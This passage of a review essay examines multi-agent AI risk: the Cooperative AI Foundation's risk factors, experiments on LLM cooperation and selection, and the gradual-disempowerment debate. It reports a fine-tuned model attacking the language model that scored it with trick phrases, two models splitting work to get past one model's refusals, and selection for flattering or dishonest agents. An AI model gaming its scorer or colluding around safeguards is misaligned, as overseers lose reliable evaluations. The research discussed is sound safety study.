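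The most useful claim in this part of the report, made in a footnote, is that more capable agents should be better at communicating and predicting each other, which will tend to reduce miscoordination. But the same abilities may make conflict and collusion worse, because there the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome we want. If this is right, we can leave much of the miscoordination problem to ordinary progress in AI, but not conflict or collusion.

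### The seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues then describe seven "risk factors", which are mechanisms that can produce these failures whatever the agents' exact objectives.

| Risk factor | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't, and may gain by hiding them | A trading agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
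| Network effects | A small change in one agent or link can alter the behaviour of the whole group | One doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents |
| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices favour some traits over others | Populations of agents became more or less cooperative over generations, depending on the model |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another can create runaway feedback | The American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes on 6 May 2010 |
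| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make threats that they can't take back | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership was incapacitated |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or capabilities that none of its members has alone | Moderation bots that each filter posts might together shift a whole site's politics |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers can combine agents or exploit the links between them | Two models together produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, against under 3% for either alone |

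Hammond and colleagues don't claim that their list of factors is complete, and the factors overlap. For example, a conflict might begin because one side has private information, escalate through feedback, and continue because neither side trusts the other to stop.

The report's evidence is uneven. In the security example, a safe but capable model handled the difficult parts of a task, while a weaker model without safeguards handled the parts the first would refuse. This is strong evidence that testing each model separately is not enough, although a human attacker would have to divide up the work. The 2010 crash is weaker evidence. Critch and Krueger attributed it to trading algorithms, but according to Hammond and colleagues, more recent studies concluded that the algorithms worsened the crash but did not cause it. The Dead Hand example did not involve modern AI.

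Emergent agency is the risk factor with the least support. The moderation bots are hypothetical, and the chapter on it is the only risk-factor chapter without its own case study. Hammond and colleagues know of no example of emergent agency among advanced AI agents that poses an obvious risk. They explain that experiments with many copies of a leading model are expensive and realistic test environments are hard to build.

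According to *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of 19 February 2025, most of the dynamics in the taxonomy "have not yet emerged". Hammond and colleagues don't estimate how likely or severe the risks are, because they think doing so will require new methods of testing. They also admit that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of having many agents, such as more widely shared power and systems that keep working when one part fails. So we can't use the taxonomy to decide whether a world with many AI agents would be more dangerous than one with a few. The report lists 44 authors but states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

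### Selection pressures

The chapter on selection pressures opens by comparing the training of a model to the development of a single organism. It compares choices by developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces.

Hammond and colleagues depart from this helpful analogy when they call gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its errors in training, the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. Gradient descent usually adjusts one model, whereas the Lewontin conditions require a population. The difference affects the remedy, because a developer can change training that rewards deception, but may lose customers by doing so if they prefer deceptive models.

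The chapter separates selection from competitive pressure more clearly. The Foundation's announcement blurs the distinction again by listing competition among the selection pressures.

The separation also helps explain Hammond and colleagues' remark that the evolutionary thinking in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* is mainly about firms and states. That description fits the *Overview*, whose main evidence was the history of two companies, but it would not fit Hendrycks's earlier paper, which discusses at length the AI agents that companies keep and copy. The Foundation's chapter cites that earlier paper when discussing what traits agents might acquire from dealing with other agents.

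Some of these traits are dispositions, meaning tendencies such as vengefulness or honesty that affect how an agent pursues whatever goal it has. Hammond and colleagues think competition could select for spiteful, aggressive or dishonest agents, especially if developers judge agents by how well they do relative to others. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to destroy 3 of its rival's points. Its own score falls by 1, but its lead over the rival grows by 2. A developer who keeps whichever agent finishes first may therefore be selecting for spite without meaning to. Whether this happens in practice is one of the questions the chapter lists as largely unanswered.

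Agents may also pick up bad dispositions from the human writing they learn from. People often assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and judge as fair whatever suits them, and both habits hinder negotiation. But learning a bias from text is closer to inheritance than to selection, because it affects which traits agents start with rather than which ones spread. Hammond and colleagues come closer to discussing selection in a footnote, where they mention that users' preferences may reinforce flattery.

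Competition can also produce undesirable capabilities. When agents exploit each other's weaknesses, each has to fix its own, which makes the contest harder for all of them. Developers have used this deliberately, for example by having AlphaGo play against itself until it was superhuman at Go. But agents in a simple game of hide-and-seek developed sophisticated tool use, and in another experiment an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel. Hammond and colleagues worry that the same process could continue after release, in contests nobody chose. AI agents could also adapt much faster than animals, because developers can update an agent's parameters, replace its components or rewrite its prompts. This speed also lets researchers test evolutionary predictions about AI more quickly than they can in biology.

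Most of the chapter's proposals concern training and testing. Developers could train agents in environments that reward cooperation and test them with a wide range of partners, including malicious ones. They could also set "honeypots", situations in which an agent appears to be unobserved and has a chance to cheat another agent. These proposals would help developers who want cooperative agents but would do less about customers who prefer uncooperative ones. For that problem, the chapter's main suggestion is more modelling and simulation.

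### The report's own experiments

Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination with two simulated cars. They fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model (trained it further on specialised examples) on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left. GPT-4 Vision described scenes on a two-lane road with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, and each GPT-3.5 model chose a move for its car. The two cars blocked the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%). Cars controlled by ordinary GPT-3.5 models did so in only 2 of 40 (5%).

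Chance could hardly explain so large a difference, but the experimenters had made one likely by teaching one model to go right and the other to go left. They report no test of two cars that follow the same country's rules, so we can't tell how many failures came from the conflicting rules and how many from fine-tuning that made the models worse drivers. The experiment does show that two agents can each follow a sensible rule and still fail together, in a way that no test of one car alone would find.

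The rewriting experiment is about network effects. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as one for teenagers, and a new copy of GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost about 6% of the answers that were still correct, so an editor who checked one rewrite might have found the loss acceptable.

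The title of this case study says that AI networks can spread "falsities and bias", but a wrong answer may only mean that a rewrite left out a fact, as a humorous version for teenagers naturally will. The experiment did not measure bias. Hammond and colleagues cite a similar study by other researchers for that part of the claim. The experiment also did not compare the AI networks with human editors, who may do no better after eight rewrites.

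In the report's last original experiment, the researchers tested whether one model would attack another that was supervising it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 120 invented documents, some written as newspaper excerpts and scientific papers, which mentioned that certain phrases can trick a language model into giving any score. Then they asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. It tried the trick in 4% of cases when it expected another language model to do the scoring, and never when it expected a human to do it. The trick sometimes earned a score of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10.

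The attacks were "unprompted", as Hammond and colleagues describe them, only in the sense that nobody asked for them; the documents had already explained how to carry them out. More worryingly, when the experimenters followed up by using the flawed scorer to reward the model during further training, the share of attempted attacks rose quickly. Bad behaviour that begins in a few per cent of cases can therefore become common if the reward system cannot detect it.

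### Cooperation over ten generations

The chapter on selection has only one case study, taken from Vallinder and Hughes's 2024 paper, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. They tested whether groups of agents built on large language models (LLMs) would learn to cooperate over many generations. Edward Hughes, who works at Google DeepMind, also co-wrote the Foundation's report.

In their version of the "Donor Game", each of twelve agents starts with 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents form pairs, and one member of each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. The roles then switch, and agents never meet the same partner again, so nobody can return a favour directly. But a donor can see what its current partner gave in the previous round, and how that partner's partner had behaved before that, going back up to three rounds. Generous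 agents can therefore earn a good reputation, and others can refuse to help stingy ones.

If every donor gives everything, each recipient has 30 units after the first round, 60 after the second and 61,440 after the twelfth. The donors in that last round have nothing, so the average is 30,720. If nobody gives anything, the average stays at 10. But in any single round, a donor keeps more by giving nothing.

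After twelve rounds, the richest six agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own and join the next game, and this continues for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes ran this five times with each of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, never mixing models within a group.

In each model's best run, the average share that agents donated rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. Strategies also became more complicated. One Claude agent in the tenth generation opened with a donation of 62% and had a formula for weighing the behaviour of three earlier donors. A GPT-4o agent in the same generation opened with 6%.

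Vallinder and Hughes also let agents spend units to destroy twice as many of a partner's, because being able to punish others helps people cooperate in experiments. The option helped Claude, which used it in only 0.06% of encounters, but Gemini used it in 14.29% and became much poorer.

Claude agents failed to develop cooperation in two of their five runs, however. In those two runs, agents donated an average of 44% and 47% in the first generation, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the runs that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs a minimum level of initial generosity. Five runs are too few to establish this, because the two failed runs would have the lowest initial donations one time in ten by chance alone.

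It is also unclear how much selection contributed to the result. In the Price equation, generosity can increase because generous agents survive more often (the covariance term) or because new agents write more generous strategies than the ones they have read (the last term). Vallinder and Hughes found some evidence of both. They describe the survival effect as quite weak, though it favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run and two of the best GPT-4o run. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, and new GPT-4o agents less so. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that this "mutation bias" drove the results.

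### Where the report's summary differs

Hammond and colleagues' summary of this experiment does not match Vallinder and Hughes's paper. In the February 2025 version of the report, Claude's cooperation rate stays at around 80–90%, GPT-4's starts at around 70% and falls, and Gemini's is the lowest and most volatile, often below 60%. But Vallinder and Hughes rank Gemini above GPT-4o, and the main text of their paper gives none of these rates.

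The rates also don't fit the numbers in the paper's main text. Claude agents donated about half of their resources in the first generation, so if "cooperation" means the share donated, it can't have been 80–90% throughout. The paper's example of a first-generation GPT-4o agent opened with a donation of 20%. The graph beside the summary in the Foundation's report comes from the paper, but it plots final resources, not cooperation rates.

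The summary also says that the models started with similar capabilities. That seems doubtful because a run cost $10.21 with Claude and $0.09 with Gemini, although price is only a rough guide to capability.

These mistakes don't undermine the chapter's general point that different models can behave very differently under the same selection. But anyone who relied on the summary would get the order of the models wrong and not learn that Claude failed in two runs out of five. Vallinder and Hughes also overstate Claude's reliability in their discussion, where they say it "reliably generates cooperative communities".

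Small tests of this kind are best at showing that something can happen. They cannot show how often it will happen among agents that people use, and a ranking of models from 2024 is very little evidence about their successors. Vallinder and Hughes claim about as much as their results support. They say the results refute the idea that all language models can evolve human-like cooperation, and one clear failure is enough to refute that.

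### Experiments on newer models

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates selection from mutation bias. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer difficult arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

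In one market, a wrong answer costs an agent 500 units. In the other, wrong answers are free, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) costs 1 unit. Bankrupt agents leave, and their replacements get rewritten copies of prompts from the five most profitable survivors. A third condition has no money, and two randomly chosen agents leave each round, which shows what the rewriting does without selection. The experimenters ran each condition ten times.

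| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| No selection | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

The collapse to 10% is striking because nobody rewarded wrong answers. Agents that worked through the arithmetic used more tokens and were more often right, with a correlation of 0.82 between token use and accuracy. An agent in the token market that uses the starting average of 309 tokens loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth. The surviving agents wrote less and got most of their answers wrong. They did not plan this, since they had no memory, received no feedback and did not know how the market paid.

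The condition without selection is important for interpreting Vallinder and Hughes. Accuracy in that condition rose by 29 percentage points, apparently because Claude tends to make prompts more thorough when it rewrites them. With only ten runs, the rise could be chance. But if it is real, researchers without this comparison would have mistaken a large mutation bias for selection. Pilgrim and colleagues compared the markets with this condition and could attribute three of the four changes to selection, all except the rise in token use when wrong answers cost money.

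These results support both sides of the argument about domestication. The market bred accurate agents when there was a fine for wrong answers, much as people breed gentle dogs, but it bred bad ones when there was a charge for tokens, because the customers paid for any answer. Few real customers would keep paying for wrong arithmetic, but they might keep paying for wrong legal or medical advice that they cannot check.

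The experiment also complicates the earlier case of the cheap assistant, whose developer could stop it from flattering users without losing a sale. Inaccuracy was not what made agents succeed in the token market either, but correcting it would have meant letting them write more, and they would then have gone bankrupt sooner. Removing a harmful trait can therefore make a product less competitive even when the trait is only a side effect of what customers pay for.

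*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines cooperation among larger groups. Joel Leibo, one of its four authors, also co-wrote the Foundation's report. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies for three games, some under a "collective" instruction to favour the group and others under a "selfish" one. The models then turned these strategies into computer code, so games with hundreds of players took little computing power to run.

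In one of the games, each player either keeps 1 unit or contributes it to a common pot, which doubles and is shared equally. If *n* is the number of players and *c* the number who contribute, the payoffs are:

- contribute: 2*c*/*n*
- keep: 2*c*/*n* + 1

Everyone gets 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But a contributor gets back only 2/*n* of the unit it puts in, which is half in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Players also see only how many others contributed in the last round, not which ones, so they can't single out free riders as Claude's agents could in the Donor Game.

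Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who choose a model and an instruction and sometimes copy another user. If user *i* earned πᵢ and user *j* earned πⱼ, the chance that *i* copies *j* is:

1 / (1 + e^−(πⱼ − πᵢ))

The chance is 50% when *i* and *j* earned the same. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so it rises to at most about 73%, when *j* earned the maximum and *i* the minimum. In larger groups, this fairly mild pressure still left the population dominated by selfish instructions and worse off as a whole.

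This supports the report's claim that alignment is not enough, because the selfish agents were doing what their users asked. It is weaker evidence that selection makes AI agents selfish against their users' wishes, since the selfishness came from the instructions. Willis and colleagues describe where such a population would tend to settle, but don't predict how soon a real population would get there.

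They suggest that designers could use such simulations to find where agents need extra mechanisms to support cooperation. *CoopEval* (2026) is a benchmark of such mechanisms, and it includes mixed populations of models that adapt towards their better-performing members. Models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, possibly because that game is simple or very common in their training data. Cooperation in a famous game is therefore weak evidence of how agents will behave in an unfamiliar one, and Vallinder and Hughes also warned against relying on a single game.

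## How did the Alignment of Complex Systems group reach gradual disempowerment?

When the founders of the Alignment of Complex Systems group announced it in 2022, they used "alignment" more broadly than most safety researchers did. They called the boundary between any two systems with different goals an "alignment interface". There is one between an AI and its developers, but also between the developers and their company, the company and its government, and different governments. Researchers usually study one interface and hold the rest fixed. For example, they might try to align the first very powerful AI with its makers and assume that it will then solve political problems.

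That approach is sensible if the problems are mostly independent. The group thought there was a significant chance that they interact strongly, and mentioned a narrow AI that is good at modelling and persuading people. Suppose a political party's campaign team has such an AI, and it does exactly what the team wants. The team has solved its own alignment problem, but voters now find it harder to judge the party, so the party has less reason to serve them. A more obedient AI would make this worse. Examples like this are a good reason to study several interfaces together, but the group had no measure of how strong the interactions are.

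Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thought the whole approach was a mistake. He told the group that the interface between developers and a single AI is far harder and more lethal than any other, and that solving it takes skills that have almost nothing to do with politics. Kulveit replied that Yudkowsky imagined a sharp line between AIs too weak to help with alignment and AIs strong enough to help but likely to kill us. Kulveit expected mostly continuous change, in which people could often notice trouble and slow down. Much of the group's later work depends on that expectation, because if Yudkowsky is right, AI will kill everyone before they can lose power gradually.

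### Agents made of agents

One of the group's main projects was "hierarchical agency", the study of agents made up of other agents. Kulveit's examples include companies and their employees, countries and their politicians, and social movements and their followers. Game theory mostly describes agents at the same level, such as two rival firms. The group wanted a "vertical game theory" for the relations between a composite agent and its parts.

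Those relations can be hostile. When a movement turns its followers into cultists, the movement becomes more of an agent and the followers become less of one. A team inside a company may want something different from the company as a whole, and the two then compete for the loyalty of individual employees. Existing theories cover only some of this. Social choice theory explains how individual preferences add up to a group decision, but not how the group changes the individuals. Models of markets and traders cover influence in both directions but allow too few kinds of interaction.

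Kulveit told Daniel Filan, in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, that something like a "physics of intelligent systems" would help alignment more than a collection of heuristics. He was sympathetic to active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts its own sensations and sometimes acts to make the predictions come true. For example, someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea can make that prediction true by picking one up. He compared the theory's state to that of quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists were still unsure which formulations were equivalent.

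In another project, the group studied ecosystems of AI services in which no single system is strong enough to take over, and asked whether patterns in them could acquire goals of their own. This is the question of emergent agency, and Kulveit led the chapter on it in the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report. The concept of hierarchical agency makes the question clearer. We describe a firm as pursuing profit even if its receptionist doesn't care about profit, and we could ask when a similar description would fit a group of AI agents.

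The 2025 chapter lacked a worrying real example, but *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't need one because it is about firms and states, which already do things that none of their members would have chosen. It examines what will happen to them when most of their parts are no longer human.

### The six claims

Kulveit wrote the paper with Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. Krueger had earlier worked with Andrew Critch on delegation among many people and many AIs, which the Prague group considered among the closest work to its own programme. Duvenaud is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic. The six released a preprint in January 2025. In July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) published a revised version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference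 on Machine Learning (ICML).

They apply the word "alignment" to large societal systems as well as to AI. An economy is aligned, in this sense, to the extent that it gives people what they want. The argument has six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways. They steer them explicitly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also rely on human labour and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people.
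3. As AI replaces this labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough together, people will permanently lose the power to command resources or influence events, and may die out.

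The argument does not require any AI to seek power or disobey anyone. Its most original claim is that societies are aligned with human interests partly because they need people, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever done without them. The last claim, that this drift ends in a permanent loss of human influence, is the hardest to establish, because Kulveit and colleagues must show that no group of people, however rich or well placed, could reverse the process.

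### Competition and dependence

According to the lay summary of *Position*, decision-makers everywhere will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist will eventually be replaced by those who don't. This is competitive pressure, and in some cases selection. It explains why people might lose their jobs and positions of authority, but not why that would be dangerous.

The danger comes from employers and governments no longer depending on human labour. Victorian mill owners competed fiercely, but they needed workers, who could strike. A world government with no rivals would face no competitive pressure, but if it ran entirely on AI labour, its citizens could not gain leverage over it by striking. This part of the argument therefore holds despite Boudry and Friederich's objection to Hendrycks, because workers would lose their bargaining power even if developers bred gentle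 AIs.

In the economy, disempowerment is at first driven mainly by competition. A firm replaces its staff with AI because its rivals have cut their costs that way. Wages then shrink as a share of income, and firms have less reason to make what wage earners want to buy. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) compares this with the fate of American horses and mules, most of which disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. Unlike horses, people can own shares and vote, and the main dispute is whether those advantages would save them.

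Gradual disempowerment could start well before AIs can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use language models, argues that workers will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Suppose a newspaper finds that reporters who let an assistant choose the angle of each story write twice as many stories, so it keeps them and lets the others go. All its journalists are still human, but the newspaper may print less of what they would have thought worth saying.

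Selection applies most literally to culture. Songs, customs and ideologies meet the Lewontin conditions, but until now they have needed people to carry them. An ideology that made its followers starve or stop working would usually lose out to others. If AIs can do the work and produce the culture, this limit disappears. Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed critique of the paper, calls this a great point.

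*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and makes culture the starting point of the process, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it states that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it cites a work from 2014, which is too early to show what those algorithms did over the following decade. Nothing in the six claims requires culture to change first either, since wages could easily fall before anybody's values change.

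The argument about the state rests mainly on governments losing their dependence on people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they can do only what officials are able to think of and willing to carry out. Competition between states adds a reason to automate, since a government may fear that a rival's army or ministries will become faster than its own.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

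In a hypothetical country, the government collects 100 units of tax a year, 70 from households and 30 from companies. A law requires human officials to make the final decision in policing and welfare cases. AI companies want it repealed and threaten to move abroad if it stays, which would cost the government 40% of its company taxes, or 12 units. Citizens want to keep the law and threaten strikes that would cost 20% of household taxes, or 14 units, so the government keeps it.

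Ten years later, AI has made the country richer but replaced much of its workforce. The government collects 30 units from households and 120 from companies. The same two threats are now worth 6 units from citizens and 48 from companies, so the government repeals the law, even though nobody has taken a bribe and every AI has done what its owner asked.

Once the law is repealed, the government replaces most of its police officers and clerks with AI. It used to need thousands of officers to break up a large protest, and some of them had relatives in the crowd. Now it needs only a few people to give the orders, so it can ignore protests at less risk, and the citizens' next threat carries less weight. The companies spend some of their new profits persuading the public that automation is progress. The government may also use AI to influence what people believe, which would make it harder for them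 to organise. More people then lose their jobs, household taxes fall again, and the next protective law is easier to repeal.

The fifth claim describes this interaction. Citizens might have used the state to protect their jobs, or used shared beliefs to protect the state, but each defence depended on the others.

The example leaves out elections, however. Voters can remove a government even if they pay no tax. The argument holds only if elections also stop constraining the government. This could happen if voters came to want what the companies want, if every party depended on the same companies, or if the government stopped holding fair elections. All three are possible, but a fall in tax revenue alone would not explain any of them.

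Kulveit and his colleagues look for support in rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources rather than on taxes from their citizens' work. Many of these states are undemocratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from taxing citizens. Norway is only a partial test, because Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

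*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is doubtful for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments spend heavily on jobs and services for citizens. The Gulf monarchies are better evidence that people can stay fairly comfortable with little say in politics. The paper recommends taxing AI use now, before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. The revenue could support people without work, but it would also give governments another reason to protect the AI industry.

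### Could aligned AIs advise and represent people?

Critics replied within days of the preprint that a well-aligned AI would warn people about what was happening. If a minister asked whether a reform would eventually strip humans of power, the AI would say yes, and the minister would choose something else. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests. It also points out that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. These people would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and each would have a truthful and extremely capable adviser.

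Some supporters deny that alignment would be enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls disempowerment the baseline outcome even if AIs are aligned to their users and developers, because people will voluntarily hand over more and more power. But that doesn't explain why people would keep handing over power after their own AIs had advised against it.

In the online discussion, the authors gave better answers. One was that companies and governments, not individuals, develop and deploy most AIs. An AI loyal to a ministry does not represent the citizen who talks to it. One author imagined such an AI politely telling a citizen that only massive government reform could prevent disempowerment, explaining that it could not legally help with that, and offering mental health advice instead.

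Another answer was that consultation takes too long. If AIs can simulate a meeting in seconds, a firm that waits several days for people to think will lose to one that doesn't. The critics reasonably replied that owners can let AIs run the firm at full speed and still decide who receives the profits, just as a rich family still owns investments it may not understand.

Advice also does little to solve a social dilemma. Even if an adviser had perfectly explained the dilemma to one of the two pharmacies that dropped their safety checks, that pharmacy would still have lost customers if it alone had kept its checks. Advisers could help the pharmacies negotiate an agreement, as the critics expect, but only if enough of the people involved want to listen. The group had noticed in 2022 that a person's own wants often conflict. If someone wants both to know the truth and to avoid upsetting news, an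 AI that keeps the news from her is following one of her preferences, but may ruin her by doing so.

The two sides also mean different things by alignment. *Position* claims that aligning AIs with their *designers'* intentions will not be sufficient. Its critics have in mind AIs that look after their users' interests, which is a much stronger condition. Such AIs would probably prevent much of the harm, but companies and governments would first have to offer them, and at present they have little reason to offer an AI that works against them.

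### Could owners and voters keep control?

People who lose their wages do not automatically lose their property. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AIs earn nothing, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, developers can make so many copies that competition drives those wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people. Human owners would then have most of the money to spend on culture and could refuse to buy whatever harmed them. Some people would fall for manipulative AIs, but others would see how badly those people were doing and imitate someone else.

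On this view, the likely result is a small and very powerful human elite. The critic estimates that *all* humans losing power despite successful technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That is a guess from notes the critic calls very rough, but the critic does identify a gap in the paper. In the worked case, citizens lost influence and the companies' shareholders gained it.

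Duvenaud answered with two historical examples in an interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2025. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. These examples show that a group that owns nearly everything at the start of a transition can still lose its share. But the manufacturers, merchants and parliaments that took over from them were all human, so Duvenaud still has to explain how humans as a whole would lose power.

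One possible explanation is that staying in control has a continuing cost. Suppose two groups of AI-run firms start with equal wealth, and only one keeps people in charge. If this costs that group half its wealth once, it will have a third of the total from then on. But if keeping people in charge slows its growth from 10% a year to 8%, its share will fall to about 29% after 50 years and 2.5% after 200. The critics in the online discussion expected something like the one-off cost, and the authors feared the continuing one. Neither side had data on which is more realistic, and there might be no cost at all if obedient AIs were just as productive.

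Even a tiny share of world output might be enough for people to live on. One critic estimated that feeding everyone on Earth costs about 1% of it, and that this share would fall as AI made the economy larger. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* responds that an AI with insatiable goals would want that 1% too. It makes a similar reply to people who trust the law to protect them. Laws that still bind after people have lost their leverage would work, but somebody has to enforce them. Either another AI enforces them, in which case its concern for humans matters, or the first AI has a built-in constraint, which is a form of alignment.

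That is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks property rights would be enough by themselves. But an AI that tries to take our last 1% for itself has goals that nobody meant to give it. The argument then depends on the familiar problem of misaligned AI, with economic change explaining why people can no longer resist. If AIs have no such goals, the objection about owners is mostly right, though it is little help to the many people who own almost nothing.

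### Is a slow process easier to correct?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recommends leaving much of the work on the problem until later. If people lose power over decades, they should have time to notice, and once the process has begun they will understand it better and have stronger AIs to help them. A sudden takeover or coup offers no such opportunity. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that AIs probably wouldn't stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of them, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person, would be working on alignment. They would probably either solve the problem or prove to be hostile, in which case the danger would be the older one of AI takeover.

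But in the worked case, citizens had the most power to reverse the trend at the beginning, when they had the least evidence of it, and their threats would have lost value as they came to understand it better. Climate change is a similar warning, since governments have had detailed scientific reports for decades but have done less than those reports call for. The slowness of the trend is therefore a good reason to expect warning signs, but a weaker reason to delay the work. It would be more prudent to decide in advance what to watch, such as the share of tax that comes from wages, and what to do if it falls sharply.

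*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also contains the best account of how people might fail to react. It describes a scenario with around 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down long-term risks, so companies stop paying for research that would reveal those risks. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as that AIs deserve to pursue their own projects. Those who insist on truthful AI start fewer companies and control a shrinking share of the economy. This account is more persuasive than the general argument because it gives a reason for each step, and most of the reasons involve selection by customers. It still depends on AIs remaining somewhat misaligned throughout.

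*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both the paper and Kasirzadeh's account of risks that accumulate for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. The worked case makes the same assumption, since company taxes quadrupled although much of the workforce had lost its wages. If those workers had stopped buying things, the companies might have earned less and cut their spending on AI. Such a slump would be a harsh way to gain time, and competition would probably resume when the economy recovered.

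### From preprint to position paper

ICML published the paper in its proceedings as an eleven-page position paper, which argues for a view and need not report new results. The new title states a conclusion, unlike the preprint's subtitle, "Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development".

The abstract changed much less. Kulveit and colleagues changed the preprint's reference to systems' implicit alignment with human *interests* to human *preferences*. This makes the argument slightly harder to defend, because a system that sells people flattering AIs may be satisfying their preferences while damaging their interests. They also rewrote the fourth claim, which is now that AI may "amplify existing misalignments" in society. In the preprint, they had claimed more cautiously that AIs may do this to the extent that a system's incentives already conflict with what people prefer.

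The lay summary repeats the preprint's executive summary almost word for word. It keeps the claims that aligning individual AIs is not enough and that disempowerment could plausibly lead to human extinction, and the admission that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

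## What did academic complex-systems researchers contribute?

Kulveit and colleagues explained in words how losing control of one institution could make it harder to keep control of the next. Academics who study evolution and complex systems had mathematical tools for working out when such feedback ends badly, but had mostly used them for other purposes, such as managing fisheries or predicting traffic. Among the academics discussed here, only Atoosa Kasirzadeh made existential risk her main subject.

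### Studying machines as biologists study animals

Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues made a version of the selection claim in *Machine behaviour*, published in *Nature* in April 2019, four years before Hendrycks's paper. They wanted scientists to observe algorithms in their surroundings, as biologists observe animals, because companies keep much of their code secret and even the full code is often not enough to predict what a system will do.

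Complex-systems researchers borrowed four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour. For a trading algorithm, a researcher would ask what triggers a trade (mechanism), how the algorithm acquired its strategy (development), why people keep using it (function) and which earlier designs it descends from (evolution). Computer scientists had made good progress on mechanism and development but had paid less attention to function and evolution.

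The discussion of function introduces selection. A profitable trading strategy spreads when programmers take it to their next employer or rivals reverse-engineer it. Websites that maximise engagement may outlast those that don't, as in the Center for AI Safety's later example of social media. Without regulation, self-driving cars that put their own passengers first may sell better than those that don't, even if they are more dangerous to pedestrians.

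Rahwan and colleagues were more cautious than Hendrycks about predicting which traits would spread. Algorithms have designers with their own aims. Companies can share safety software across a whole industry, and a single update can bring an improvement to millions of cars. Patents and privacy laws limit what developers can copy. Some traits persist only because developers all built on the same early design, so a researcher who finds a harmful trait in many systems can't assume that competition favoured it. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't estimate how strongly selection favours any particular trait.

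### When does safety spread?

Evolutionary game theory offers a way to work this out, at least on paper. Its best-known formula is the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

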